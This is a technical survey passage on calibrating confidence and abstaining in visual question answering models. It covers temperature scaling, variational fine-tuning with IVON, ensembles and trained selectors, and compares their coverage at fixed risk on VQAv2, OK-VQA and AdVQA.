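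The lower probability of longer answers is partly justified, since they can go wrong in more places. But they also have more possible wordings, such as "on the table" and "on a table", which split the probability of what is really one answer. Taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities removes the penalty for length, but it can hide a weak token. Probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.5 have a geometric mean of 0.79, while the lowest of the three shows that the model was close to guessing one of the words.

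Since almost 90% of VQA answers are a single word, answer length probably has little effect on VQAv2. It may matter more on AdVQA, where an unusual answer such as "sanssouci" is likely to take several tokens.

### BLIP on familiar and shifted questions

Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, tested how well MaxProb separates right answers from wrong ones under shift. They used a version of BLIP with about 200 million parameters, fine-tuned on VQAv2 and another set of questions about images. The test covered 40,000 validation questions from VQAv2, 5,000 from OK-VQA and 10,000 from AdVQA. For each question, BLIP scored every answer on a list of the dataset's most common answers, and its top score became the confidence. This table shows the accuracy of the answers that remain after rejecting the least confident ones:

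| Share rejected | VQAv2 | OK-VQA | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 47.7% | 43.0% |
| 40% | 98.4% | 60.4% | 58.0% |
| 50% | 99.4% | 64.7% | 60.1% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 90.9% | 69.3% |

On VQAv2, BLIP was nearly perfect when it skipped the 40% of questions it was least certain about. On the other two datasets, 35% to 40% of its remaining answers were wrong even when it skipped half the questions.

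MaxProb fails differently on the two shifted datasets. On OK-VQA, many right answers have low confidence, so they are hard to tell from wrong ones and a confidence threshold discards both. High confidence is still informative, since 91% of the most confident tenth of answers are right. On AdVQA, many wrong answers have high confidence, and 31% of even the most confident tenth are wrong. At 20% risk, BLIP could answer 25% of OK-VQA questions but only 1% of AdVQA questions. ALBEF, a similar model, could answer 21% and less than 1%, respectively.

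This may be because a model that lacks the outside knowledge for an OK-VQA question spreads its probability over several plausible answers, so even a correct guess gets a low confidence score. AdVQA's questions look more familiar, so the model is more likely to rely on a shortcut and answer confidently.

The VQAv2 result may be inflated. BLIP answered 55% of the questions at 1% risk, compared with 32% for the larger of Wieczorek and colleagues' two BEiT-3 models after ordinary fine-tuning. The public BLIP model may have trained on some of the validation questions, which developers often add to the training data before entering the official VQA test. This is only a suspicion, because Khan and Fu's count of 440,000 training questions matches the training set alone. If it is correct, the contrast with the shifted datasets is exaggerated, but BLIP still made confident mistakes on AdVQA.

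### Temperature and vector scaling

Guo and colleagues suggest that networks become overconfident because, once they get almost all their training examples right, they can still reduce their training loss by becoming more confident. In one of their experiments, an image classifier's test error fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities became less accurate. Wieczorek and colleagues saw a related pattern when fine-tuning VQA models, in which coverage at very low risk began to fall well before accuracy did.

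If training has made all the logits too large, dividing them by one number may be enough to correct them. Temperature scaling does this after training, without changing the model's weights:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

Here zₖ is the logit for answer k and T is the temperature. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a temperature below 1 spreads them apart. The developer chooses T on held-out questions to minimise the average of −log p for the right answers, a loss that penalises confident mistakes heavily. For a classifier with sigmoids, the confidence becomes σ(zₖ / T), where σ is the sigmoid function. A logit of 3 gives 0.95 at T = 1 and 0.82 at T = 2. Temperature scaling never changes a classifier's answer, because the highest logit stays the highest.

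Vector scaling gives each answer its own scale and offset, replacing zₖ with wₖzₖ + bₖ. Temperature scaling is the special case in which every wₖ is 1/T and every bₖ is 0 (*probly*, 2026). Suppose a classifier's confidence is 0.88 (a logit of 2) whether it answers "yes" or "3", but it is right 95% of the time on "yes" and 60% on "3". Offsets of about +0.9 and −1.6 would correct both, whereas a single temperature could only raise both confidences or lower both.

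With 3,129 possible answers, vector scaling's flexibility requires fitting 6,258 parameters, many of them for answers that rarely occur. According to *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019), Guo and colleagues found that vector scaling tended to give a slightly higher ECE than temperature scaling. It can also change the model's answers, though CLIP-ViL's accuracy fell only from 70.01% to 69.97%.

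### When temperature changes the order of questions

When a model applies a separate sigmoid to each answer, temperature scaling cannot change how questions rank by confidence, which is what selective prediction depends on. It divides every logit by the same positive T, so if one question's top logit is higher than another's, it stays higher.

An experiment in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) confirms that rescaling a finished confidence value has the same limit. In Wieczorek and colleagues' results on NLVR2, a set of true-or-false statements about photographs, temperature scaling cut the larger BEiT-3 model's ECE from 0.041 to 0.012 but left its coverage at 1% risk unchanged at 41.14%.

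With a softmax, the order can change, because confidence depends on the chosen answer's lead over every rival:

MaxProb = 1 / [ 1 + Σⱼ exp( −(z_top − zⱼ) / T ) ],

where the sum runs over the other answers. Consider two questions with three possible answers each:

| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, −10 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.79 | 0.49 |

The first question has one other answer that scores close to the top answer, while the second has two that score further below it. At a temperature of 1, the one close answer lowers the top answer's probability more. Raising the temperature makes score gaps matter less, so the two lower-scoring answers together eventually reduce that probability more than the close one does.

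Whitehead and colleagues left temperature scaling out of their experiments, arguing that it cannot change the ranking. This holds for sigmoid confidences, but temperature scaling can change the ranking under the softmax they applied at test time. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) uses this effect by choosing the temperature that gives the lowest AURC on held-out data, whether or not it gives the best calibration. It is uncertain how much this helps. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* cites one study in which temperature scaling improved selective prediction and another that argues calibration can make it worse. It concludes that simple rescaling rarely changes the order much.

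For a generator, temperature can also change which of two answers of different lengths has the higher confidence. Suppose every token has only one plausible alternative. The token in a one-token answer has a logit 2 higher than its alternative, while each token in a two-token answer has a logit 3 higher. At T = 1, the short answer has a confidence of 0.88 and the long one 0.91. At T = 2, the short answer has 0.73 and the long one 0.67, because the long answer's confidence is the product of two token probabilities and the higher temperature lowers both.

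### What vector scaling achieved on VQAv2

Vector scaling adjusts each answer separately, so unlike temperature scaling, it can change the order even with sigmoids. Whitehead et al. and Wieczorek et al. both fitted it on part of the VQAv2 validation set and tested it on another part. The first two rows come from Whitehead et al., and the other three come from Wieczorek et al.'s models with ordinary fine-tuning.

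| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Coverage at 1% risk before | Coverage at 1% risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViL | 0.197 | 0.152 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| VisualBERT | 0.146 | 0.117 | 6.9% | 9.7% |
| ViLT | 0.061 | 0.024 | 10.6% | 13.3% |
| BEiT-3, smaller | 0.041 | 0.017 | 18.6% | 20.8% |
| BEiT-3, larger | 0.039 | 0.016 | 32.2% | 34.5% |

Coverage rose for every model, mostly by two or three points. CLIP-ViL gained the most, but at 5% risk its coverage rose only from 34.1% to 36.0%.

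The ECE of CLIP-ViL and VisualBERT remained high after scaling. This may be partly because Whitehead and colleagues fitted the scaling with sigmoids but then put the adjusted logits through a softmax, so the fitting corrected different probabilities from the ones they used as confidence. Their stricter scoring rule also affects the ECE.

### What a temperature from VQAv2 can repair on AdVQA

Guo and colleagues assume that the questions used to fit a temperature come from the same distribution as the test questions. If the distributions differ, a temperature fitted on VQAv2 can still correct overconfidence that the model shows everywhere. It cannot account for a further drop in accuracy on AdVQA, because the size of that drop cannot be estimated from VQAv2 data. Temperature scaling may therefore improve calibration only partially, as it did for the ordinarily fine-tuned CLIP model on shifted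 images.

Whitehead and colleagues tested vector scaling only on VQAv2, and Wieczorek and colleagues tested scaling only on VQAv2 and NLVR2. Khan and Fu's appendix provides some indirect evidence for AdVQA. BLIP's raw scores all lay between 0 and about 0.07, so Khan and Fu rescaled them so they could be read as probabilities. They call the method temperature scaling, but their published values are the raw scores multiplied by a constant and capped at 1.

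Khan and Fu chose each constant to minimize calibration error on the same predictions they were evaluating. An operator could not do this without knowing the right answers, so the results should be a best case. In the appendix, they compare confidence with accuracy for all the answers, then for the most confident 90%, 80% and so on. Averaged over these ten overlapping groups, the gap was 0.015 on VQAv2, 0.058 on OK-VQA and 0.305 on AdVQA. They conclude that BLIP is systematically overconfident on AdVQA but not on OK-VQA.

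The AdVQA figure appears to contain an error. The appendix gives the constant for AdVQA as 12.5, but the published values are about 19.9 times the raw scores, which matches the constant for OK-VQA. With 12.5, the average gap on AdVQA would be about 0.035. BLIP's confidence on AdVQA would then look fairly well calibrated by this measure, although 31% of the most confident tenth of its answers would still be wrong.

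The raw scores also show what would happen if an operator used the constant from VQAv2, which is 19.3:

| Test set | Average confidence | Accuracy | Average gap over the ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA | 39% | 48% | 0.06 |
| AdVQA | 62% | 43% | 0.29 |

The constant from VQAv2 works about as well on OK-VQA as the one chosen for OK-VQA, but it leaves BLIP very overconfident on AdVQA. Collecting labeled AdVQA questions would not fully solve the problem for a system that also receives ordinary questions, because a constant of 12.5 would give BLIP an average confidence of about 53% on VQAv2, where 84% of its answers are right.

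Vector scaling could also make a model overconfident on AdVQA's yes/no questions. If the model's yes/no answers are reliable on VQAv2, the method may learn to give them higher confidence. But AdVQA includes a yes/no question only if MoViE+MCAN answered it incorrectly, so a model that makes similar mistakes would be less accurate on these questions.

Temperature scaling does not change the ranking of sigmoid confidences, even with a perfect temperature. This limits how much it can improve abstention, which matters because Dancette and colleagues found that MaxProb allowed less than 5% coverage at 1% risk when only a tenth of the questions came from AdVQA.

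A simple, direct test would be to fit one temperature on VQAv2 and another on half of AdVQA, then compare the model's ECE under each on the other half. The difference would measure how much of the calibration error comes from fitting on the wrong distribution.

### Token probabilities in larger models

More recently, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models from the InternVL and Qwen-VL families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*. Their results show how token probabilities behave in larger models on tasks including science questions, exam-style questions and open-ended descriptions, but they did not test on AdVQA.

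For each token, they calculated the entropy of the model's next-token distribution,

H = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v),

where v runs over all possible tokens. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. They took either the average over the answer or the highest value. The highest value usually did slightly better, which suggests that one uncertain token often reveals a mistake. Using the probabilities of the chosen tokens instead gave similar results.

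They also tested P(true), which shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and uses the probability of "true" as the confidence. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over all twelve models:

| Source of confidence | Short answers | Sentences | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token entropy, T = 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Highest token entropy, T = 1 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
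| P(true) | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The models generated their answers at a temperature of 0.1, which makes the output more predictable but the probabilities less informative. If only two tokens are possible and their logits differ by one, the likelier token gets a probability of 0.99995. Seifi and colleagues therefore ran each model again at a temperature of 1, only to measure its uncertainty. This run could produce different words, so it did more than rescale the original probabilities. It raised coverage at 20% risk on short answers from 32% to 49%, compared with the 78% that a perfect ranking would have allowed.

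Token entropy was much less useful for long answers, whose correctness depends less on any single token. P(true) stayed more useful because it scores the whole answer. It also outperformed asking the model to state its confidence as a number, with an average AUROC of 0.71 against 0.60.

Token entropy was no more informative in larger models. Its average AUROC stayed at 0.67 to 0.68 across the three size groups, while P(true)'s rose from 0.66 for the smallest models to 0.75 for the largest. Coverage can still improve with size because larger models are right more often. With token entropy at a temperature of 1, Qwen3-VL's coverage at 20% risk rose from 22% with 2 billion parameters to 40% with 32 billion, even though AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.63.

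Seifi and colleagues also converted each method's scores into probabilities, using up to 60 labeled questions from each test set. Every method had an ECE between 0.11 and 0.13, no better than assigning the overall error rate to every answer.

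## Training the model to estimate its uncertainty

Temperature and vector scaling adjust a model's confidence after training. Variational fine-tuning changes the training so that the model's confidence depends on how much its answers vary across plausible weights.

### A distribution over weights

Ordinary fine-tuning produces a single value for each weight, although many other settings of the weights would fit the training questions about as well. Those settings would probably all give the same answer about the color of a cat, because the training data contain many such questions, but they might give different answers about the brand of a television. A model with only one setting cannot show this difference and may answer both questions with high confidence.

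Variational learning replaces the single setting θ with a probability distribution q(θ). To keep the computation manageable, researchers usually give each weight its own bell curve, with mean m and variance v, and treat the weights as independent. Training minimizes

L(q) = λ E_q[ℓ̄(θ)] + KL(q ‖ p).

Here ℓ̄ is the average training loss, and E_q averages it over weights drawn from q. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far q is from a prior p, a broad bell curve centered on zero. The constant λ is usually the number of training examples, so the training loss counts for more as the training set grows.

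The two terms pull the variances in opposite directions. Suppose that, for one weight, the loss is a parabola with curvature h and the prior has variance 1/(λδ). The part of L that depends on v is then

½ [ λ(h + δ)v − ln v ],

which is smallest when v = 1 / (λ(h + δ)). A weight gets a narrow range if small changes to it would sharply raise the loss, and a wide one if they would hardly matter.

To answer a question, the system draws S complete sets of weights, runs the model once with each, and averages the probabilities:

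μ(x) = (1/S) Σₛ f(x; θₛ).

The model chooses the answer with the highest average probability across the samples and uses that average as its confidence. The average falls when the samples disagree, but if every plausible setting relies on the same shortcut, all the samples give the same wrong answer and the confidence stays high.

### How IVON learns the distribution

Earlier variational methods either trained large networks poorly or cost much more than ordinary training. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, introduced an optimizer called IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton) that avoids most of the extra cost. Each training step has five parts:

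1. Draw weights θ from q and calculate the gradient ĝ of the loss on a small batch of examples.
2. Estimate the curvature: ĥ = ĝ(θ − m) / v.
3. Update its running average: h ← β₂h + (1 − β₂)ĥ + (1 − β₂)²(h − ĥ)² / (2(h + δ)).
4. Move the mean: m ← m − α(ḡ + δm) / (h + δ), where ḡ is a running average of the gradients and α is the learning rate.
5. Reset the variance: v ← 1 / (λ(h + δ)).

The second part estimates curvature without computing second derivatives. Suppose a weight has a curvature of 2, a variance of 0.01 and a gradient of 1 at its mean. A draw 0.1 above the mean has a gradient of 1.2, so ĥ = 1.2 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 12. A draw 0.1 below has a gradient of 0.8, so ĥ = −8. The two estimates average to 2, the true curvature, but each is far off, so IVON changes h very slowly. With β₂ = 0.99995, the value Wieczorek and colleagues used, IVON multiplies each new estimate by only 1/20,000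 when it updates h.

Negative estimates could eventually make the variance negative, which is invalid. The last term in the third part prevents this. If a is the old value of h + δ and d is (1 − β₂)(ĥ − h), the new value is [a² + (a + d)²] / (2a), which is never less than a/2.

The fourth part resembles AdamW, the standard optimizer for fine-tuning, except that AdamW divides by the square root of an average of squared gradients. Training time is also similar. Shen and colleagues measured no extra training time on a small image network, but 19% more on a language model with 355 million parameters. Fine-tuning on VQAv2 took 0.8% longer than with AdamW for ViLT and 4.2% longer for the larger BEiT-3.

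### Dropout and ensembles

Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. An older method, Monte Carlo dropout, keeps doing this at test time and, like IVON, averages the predictions from several passes. A model already trained with dropout needs no extra training, but the developer sets the amount of randomness by hand, whereas IVON learns it for each weight.

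*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) averages the predictions of several separately trained models. Separate training runs can reach quite different solutions, while IVON's samples all lie around one mean. An ensemble of three models takes three times as much training as a single model but needs only three passes per question, compared with the 64 that Wieczorek and colleagues used for dropout and for IVON.

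Ensembles can still miss shared mistakes, such as the many that the two MoViE+MCAN models had in common on AdVQA.

### Results on VQAv2

Wieczorek and colleagues call their method Variational VQA. They fine-tuned ViLT and two sizes of BEiT-3 on VQAv2 with IVON and with AdamW, using three seeds for each. These are the results for the larger BEiT-3:

| Method | Models trained | Passes per question | Accuracy | ECE | Coverage at 1% risk | Effective reliability, cost 100 |
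|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 78.6% | 0.039 | 32.15% | 17.8% |
| Variational, means only | 1 | 1 | 79.0% | 0.035 | 35.35% | 21.3% |
| Dropout | 1 | 64 | 78.4% | 0.018 | 34.52% | 20.7% |
| Variational | 1 | 64 | 78.9% | 0.018 | 37.05% | 23.2% |
| Ordinary ensemble | 3 | 3 | 79.5% | 0.020 | 36.95% | 19.8% |
| Dropout ensemble | 3 | 192 | 79.2% | 0.011 | 38.12% | 22.8% |
| Variational ensemble | 3 | 192 | 79.1% | 0.015 | 37.97% | 23.9% |

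Variational fine-tuning halved the ECE with almost no change in accuracy. It let the model answer about five more questions in a hundred at 1% risk, but only 1.5 more at 5% risk. The method mainly helps keep confident mistakes out of the small group of answers that a cautious operator would accept.

The model in the second row uses only the mean of each weight, so it takes no more compute to run than the ordinary model. It achieves about two thirds of the coverage gain, although it cannot measure disagreement between samples. The variational training must therefore have led to better weights. Shen and colleagues suggest that variational learning favors weights for which small changes barely affect the loss, which may explain this.

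The version that uses only the means is less dependable elsewhere. It raised ViLT's ECE on VQAv2 from 0.061 to 0.071. On NLVR2, a dataset of true-or-false statements about photographs, it lowered the larger BEiT-3's coverage at 1% risk from 41.1% to 31.1%, while using 64 samples raised it to 49.2%.

Dropout matched the variational model's calibration and achieved about half its coverage gain. These results give little reason to switch optimizers if the only goal is well-calibrated probabilities on VQAv2.

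The ordinary ensemble almost matched the variational model's coverage at 1% risk and was slightly more accurate. The ensemble needs more training, but it runs three passes instead of the variational model's 64, so in a heavily used system it could soon use less compute overall. The variational model was clearly better when each wrong answer carried a penalty of 100. It was also clearly better with ViLT, where it reached 19.7% coverage and the ensemble reached 12.3%. The ViLT result is not due to IVON alone, because Wieczorek and colleagues also kept dropout on when they sampled that model's weights. For the larger BEiT-3, the variational model's advantage over dropout at 1% risk disappeared once every method used three models.

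Vector scaling also narrows the gap, since it helps the ordinary models more. This table gives coverage at 1% risk:

| Model | Ordinary | Variational | Gap | Ordinary, scaled | Variational, scaled | Gap, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 10.6% | 19.7% | 9.1 | 13.3% | 19.9% | 6.6 |
| BEiT-3, smaller | 18.6% | 24.7% | 6.1 | 20.8% | 25.3% | 4.4 |
| BEiT-3, larger | 32.2% | 37.1% | 4.9 | 34.5% | 37.8% | 3.3 |

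Wieczorek and colleagues' claim that their method achieves a lower ECE than vector scaling holds for ViLT (0.019 against 0.024) but not for BEiT-3, where both ordinary models had a slightly lower ECE after scaling than the unscaled variational ones. The coverage results are stronger evidence for variational training, because its advantage of three to seven points remains after scaling.

### A score that penalizes disagreement

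Averaging hides some of what the samples reveal. Two answers can have the same average confidence even though the samples agree closely on one and vary widely on the other. Wieczorek and colleagues therefore subtract the standard deviation σ of the chosen answer's probability across the samples:

g(x) = μ(x) − σ(x).

Suppose four samples give one answer probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.91. Their mean is 0.92 and their standard deviation is 0.02, so the score is 0.90. For another question, the samples give 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.75. Their mean is 0.93, but their standard deviation is 0.12, so the score is 0.81. A system that ranks by this risk-averse score would answer the first question before the second, whereas ranking by the mean would reverse the order.

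On VQAv2, the score raised the larger BEiT-3's coverage at 1% risk from 36.0% to 37.05%, about a fifth of the total gain over ordinary training. It added 0.8 points for the smaller BEiT-3 and 0.4 for ViLT. The largest benefit was on NLVR2 at 0.5% risk, where the smaller BEiT-3's coverage rose from 10.6% to 15.4%. The score made almost no difference at 5% risk and brought no consistent benefit with dropout.

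Wieczorek and colleagues also interpret the score as a lower bound that the true probability exceeds about 84% of the time, assuming that the samples follow a bell curve. Probabilities near 1 cannot follow a bell curve. In the second example, a bell curve with mean 0.93 and standard deviation 0.12 would put 28% of the samples above 1. The score is better understood as a way to improve the ranking. It is also too low to be a calibrated confidence, so a system that shows users a percentage should use the mean.

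The change in confidence can be large in individual cases. For a picture with nine cut slices, the ordinary and variational versions of the larger BEiT-3 both answered "1" when asked how many slices were cut. The ordinary model's confidence was 0.987. Wieczorek and colleagues report 0.593 and 0.486 for the variational model, which abstained. However, they chose such examples for their large differences in confidence, and they also show cases where the variational model answered wrongly and the ordinary one abstained.

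### Avoiding 64 passes

Drawing only a few weight samples saves time but can fail to improve selective prediction. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wieczorek, de Andrade et al., 2026) found that the smaller BEiT-3 could answer 22.1% of VQAv2 questions at 1% risk with its mean weights, 21.8% with two samples and 22.7% with four. Each sample adds noise to the weights, and two are too few to average it out. Two samples were enough to improve calibration, however, lowering ECE from 0.038 to 0.025.

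Their alternative passes a mean and a variance through each layer. If a layer multiplies an input x by a weight w, and the two are independent, the output has

mean = μ_w μ_x and variance = (σ_w² + μ_w²)σ_x² + σ_w² μ_x².

For a weight with mean 2 and variance 0.01 and an input with mean 3 and variance 0.04, the output has mean 6 and variance 4.01 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 9 ≈ 0.25. The researchers derive similar rules for the other layers. Errors accumulate because the rules treat dependent quantities as independent, so the researchers also fit scaling factors for the variances on held-out data.

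This single pass took 2.3 times as long as an ordinary one and roughly doubled memory use. It reached 24.6% coverage at 1% risk, about the same as 64 samples with the risk-averse score. Its ECE was 0.032, compared with 0.018 for 64 samples, so it preserved the coverage gain better than the calibration gain. The tests did not include AdVQA or models that generate their answers word by word.

Sampling has improved calibration and coverage in one generative multimodal model, on questions about audio rather than images. In *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference*, Chen (2026) used IVON with LoRA to fine-tune a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni on multiple-choice questions about sounds. Over ten seeds, eight samples reduced the average ECE from 0.157 to 0.095 and raised coverage at 1% risk from 3.8% to 19.5%. Using only the mean weights gave 16.6% coverage, and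 four samples or fewer could again do worse than the mean. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) also reports better calibration for text-only language models. Neither result covers free-form answers to shifted questions about images.

### BEiT-3 on mixtures with AdVQA

Wieczorek and colleagues tested the models fine-tuned on VQAv2 on the mixtures that Dancette and colleagues had designed. Accuracy fell equally fast for the ordinary and variational versions of the larger BEiT-3, while the variational version stayed better calibrated. Coverage at 1% risk fell steeply for both:

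| Share from AdVQA | Ordinary | Variational | Gap in points | Variational / ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32.2% | 37.3% | 5.1 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 25.4% | 30.2% | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 33% | 11.0% | 15.8% | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 6.0% | 10.5% | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 67% | 2.6% | 6.5% | 3.9 | 2.5 |

When two thirds of the questions come from AdVQA, the variational model can answer 2.5 times as many as the ordinary one. It still abstains on more than 93% of them, although it would answer well over half correctly.

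Coverage also differs greatly by type of question. Each cell below gives the ordinary model's coverage first and the variational model's second, with the 1% limit applied to all answers together:

| Share from AdVQA | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.1% / 58.9% | 6.5% / 13.2% | 20.0% / 26.7% |
| 10% | 48.5% / 51.4% | 2.6% / 7.6% | 14.5% / 20.7% |
| 33% | 26.7% / 32.8% | 0.0% / 1.1% | 4.0% / 9.3% |
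| 50% | 16.3% / 24.7% | 0.0% / 0.2% | 1.5% / 5.3% |
| 67% | 7.8% / 17.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.6% / 2.8% |

On VQAv2 alone, most of the gain comes from open questions, and coverage of number questions doubles. In the last mixture, most of the gain comes from yes/no questions, which make up about four fifths of the questions the variational model answers. Neither model answers any number questions in that mixture, although they make up 26% of it.

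The risk within each question type may also differ from 1%. A low error rate on open questions could offset a higher one on yes/no questions, and the coverage figures would not show this difference.

### Is the variational model more robust?

Because the ratio between the two models' coverage grows with AdVQA's share, Wieczorek and colleagues suggest that variational training may be "fundamentally more robust" to shifted data. The ratio alone is weak evidence, since a gap of about four points produces a much larger ratio at 2.6% coverage than at 32%. In percentage points, the variational model loses slightly more coverage between the first and last mixtures than the ordinary model does (30.8 versus 29.6).

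The gap stays nearly constant, so the variational model keeps more of its coverage advantage than it would if the AdVQA questions only diluted the mixture. If both models abstained on every AdVQA question and kept answering the same VQAv2 questions, their coverage would fall in proportion to VQAv2's share. The gap would then shrink from 5.1 points to 1.7 in the last mixture, whereas the actual gap there is 3.9.

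This could still happen if the variational model were no better at recognizing AdVQA questions it would get wrong. Confident mistakes on AdVQA use up part of the error allowance, so the remaining answers must contain fewer errors. On VQAv2 alone, where there is no shift, the variational model's coverage rises from 1.02 times the ordinary model's at 5% risk to 1.15 times at 1% and 1.30 times at 0.5%. Adding AdVQA may have a similar effect to tightening the limit.

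Comparing the models' AUROC on AdVQA alone would help separate these explanations. If the variational model's AUROC were no higher than the others', its advantage on the mixtures would come from VQAv2. The comparison should include dropout and ensembles, since the published coverage figures for the mixtures are only for ordinary and variational training.

Studies of image classifiers give some reason to test those alternatives. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) found that every method it tested gave worse uncertainty estimates under shift, that good calibration on familiar data usually did not carry over to shifted data, and that ensembles did best under shift. Shen and colleagues tested IVON on artificially corrupted photographs. It did best under mild corruption, but SWAG, which fits a bell curve to the weights a network passes through late in training, clearly beat it under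 severe corruption. AdVQA changes the questions rather than the photographs, so neither study shows how these methods would perform on it.

The variational model is still the better of the two for every mixture tested, and its higher coverage is useful to an operator whichever explanation is correct. The explanation matters more for predicting what would happen on a different kind of shift.

### Tuning, and when to stop training

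IVON takes more tuning than AdamW. The most important additional setting is the initial curvature h₀, which determines how widely the weights vary at the start. BEiT-3 began with h₀ = 0.5 and λ = 500,000, which gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.002. When Shen and colleagues trained a small image classifier, h₀ = 0.001 produced so much noise that accuracy stayed at chance, about 10%. Every value from 0.1 to 5 gave about 92% accuracy or more, but ECE ranged from 0.007 to 0.039, so a value that gives good accuracy may not give good calibration.

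On VQAv2, Wieczorek and colleagues found that the learning rate multiplied by h₀ should be about 0.01, so only one of the two needs to be tuned. The rule may not apply to other tasks, since their follow-up work on NLVR2 used settings with a product of 0.05. They also had to limit the size of the gradients because the curvature estimate often diverged otherwise.

*Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that IVON diverged on 14 of 20 seeds even after an exhaustive search for good settings. The network had only 83 weights and was trained on 200 examples, so this is weak evidence of how often IVON would diverge on BEiT-3. Still, the result suggests that a developer should run several seeds before relying on IVON for a new task.

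Differences in tuning may also have favored the variational BEiT-3 models. According to the follow-up paper, the researchers chose IVON's settings for low AURC on validation data. The ordinary BEiT-3 models mostly used published settings, which their developers presumably chose for accuracy. Some of the coverage gain could therefore come from this tuning, and tuning AdamW for low AURC too would show how much.

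When to stop training matters for both optimizers. Wieczorek and colleagues consistently saw coverage at very low risk begin to fall first, then coverage at higher risk, and accuracy last. One likely reason is that a few new confident mistakes can sharply reduce coverage at 1% risk while hardly changing average accuracy. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy, or the lowest validation loss, may therefore choose one whose most confident answers have already become less reliable.

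They instead kept the checkpoint with the highest average coverage over five risk limits:

C@(1–5)% = (C@1% + C@2% + C@3% + C@4% + C@5%) / 5.

Choosing a checkpoint by the average is less sensitive to one or two mistakes than choosing by C@1% alone. The paper gives no figures for how much coverage this saves, but the method requires no change to the model and works with ordinary fine-tuning. A developer only has to save a checkpoint after each epoch and calculate the average on validation questions. If those questions all come from VQAv2, the chosen checkpoint may not be the best one for AdVQA.

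## Training a separate selector to decide when to abstain

A selector is a small second network that predicts whether the VQA model's answer is right. The VQA model still chooses the answer, but the selector's prediction replaces the model's own probability as the confidence score. On VQAv2, adding a selector can raise coverage at 1% risk more than variational fine-tuning does. In the published tests, most of that coverage disappears once a third or more of the questions come from AdVQA.

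### What the selector reads and predicts

Whitehead and colleagues trained VQA models on the VQAv2 training set and froze their weights. For each model, they then trained a two-layer selector on 86,000 validation questions that the model had not been trained on. They trained the selector to predict the VQA accuracy of the model's answer from the model's representation of the question, its representation of the image given the question, a representation that combines the two, and its scores for the possible answers.

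For CLIP-ViL, the selector raised coverage at 1% risk to 15.7%, compared with 6.8% for MaxProb and 12.4% for vector scaling. (Whitehead and colleagues reported 16.3% in the conference version of their paper and later revised it.) The gain was smaller at higher risk limits. Coverage rose from 34.1% to 37.9% at 5% risk and hardly changed at 20%.

To find out what the selector needs, Whitehead and colleagues trained versions with fewer inputs or a simpler target:

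| What the selector reads | What it predicts | Coverage at 1% risk | Coverage at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image alone | VQA accuracy | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Question alone | VQA accuracy | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| Answer scores | VQA accuracy | 5.1% | 54.3% |
| Combined representation | VQA accuracy | 13.3% | 51.3% |
| All four inputs | VQA accuracy | 12.9% | 55.6% |
| All four inputs | right or wrong | 6.5% | 55.2% |

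A selector given only the question works fairly well at 10% risk, because some kinds of question are much easier than others. It is useless at 1% risk, where selection depends on whether the particular image makes the question hard. At 1% risk, the combined representation did about as well as all four inputs. The 0.4-point difference between them means little because these are single runs.

Training the selector on a right-or-wrong label instead of VQA accuracy halved coverage at 1% risk. In the sofa example, "white" scores 1 and "tan" scores 0.6. A label that counts both as right does not train the selector to rank "white" higher, even though accepting "tan" adds to the risk.

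Two examples show how the selector's decisions differ from MaxProb's. Asked what a man was doing, CLIP-ViL correctly answered "skateboarding". MaxProb abstained, probably because "skating" and "riding skateboard" took some of the probability, but the selector accepted the answer. Shown a picture of a cat and asked whether the bird was looking at the camera, the model answered "yes". MaxProb accepted this answer, and the selector abstained.

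An operator could instead use the 86,000 questions to train a better VQA model. Dancette and colleagues tried this with CLIP-ViL, and coverage at 1% risk with MaxProb rose only from 5.0% to 5.5%. A selector trained on the same questions reached 15.8%.

### Why a selector can fail on questions the model has already learned

Setting questions aside for the selector means the VQA model cannot learn from them and the selector cannot learn from the much larger training set. Training both networks on all the questions would avoid this, but the VQA model answers questions it was trained on more accurately than new ones. In the extreme case, a model that has memorized its training set answers every question in it correctly, so the selector's target is always 1 and it learns to accept everything.

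A selector trained on the same data as its model can fail if the model is much more accurate on that data than on new questions. For CLIP-ViL, the gap is about 17 points. When Dancette and colleagues trained CLIP-ViL and its selector on the same data, coverage at 1% risk was only 6.5%.

OFA-Base had a smaller gap, with 82.9% accuracy in training and 75.2% on new questions. Its selector worked better when it shared the model's training data (26.6% coverage) than when it used only held-out questions (23.8%), apparently because the extra data helped more than the cleaner labels. A developer can check this gap before deciding how to train a selector.

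### Learning from Your Peers

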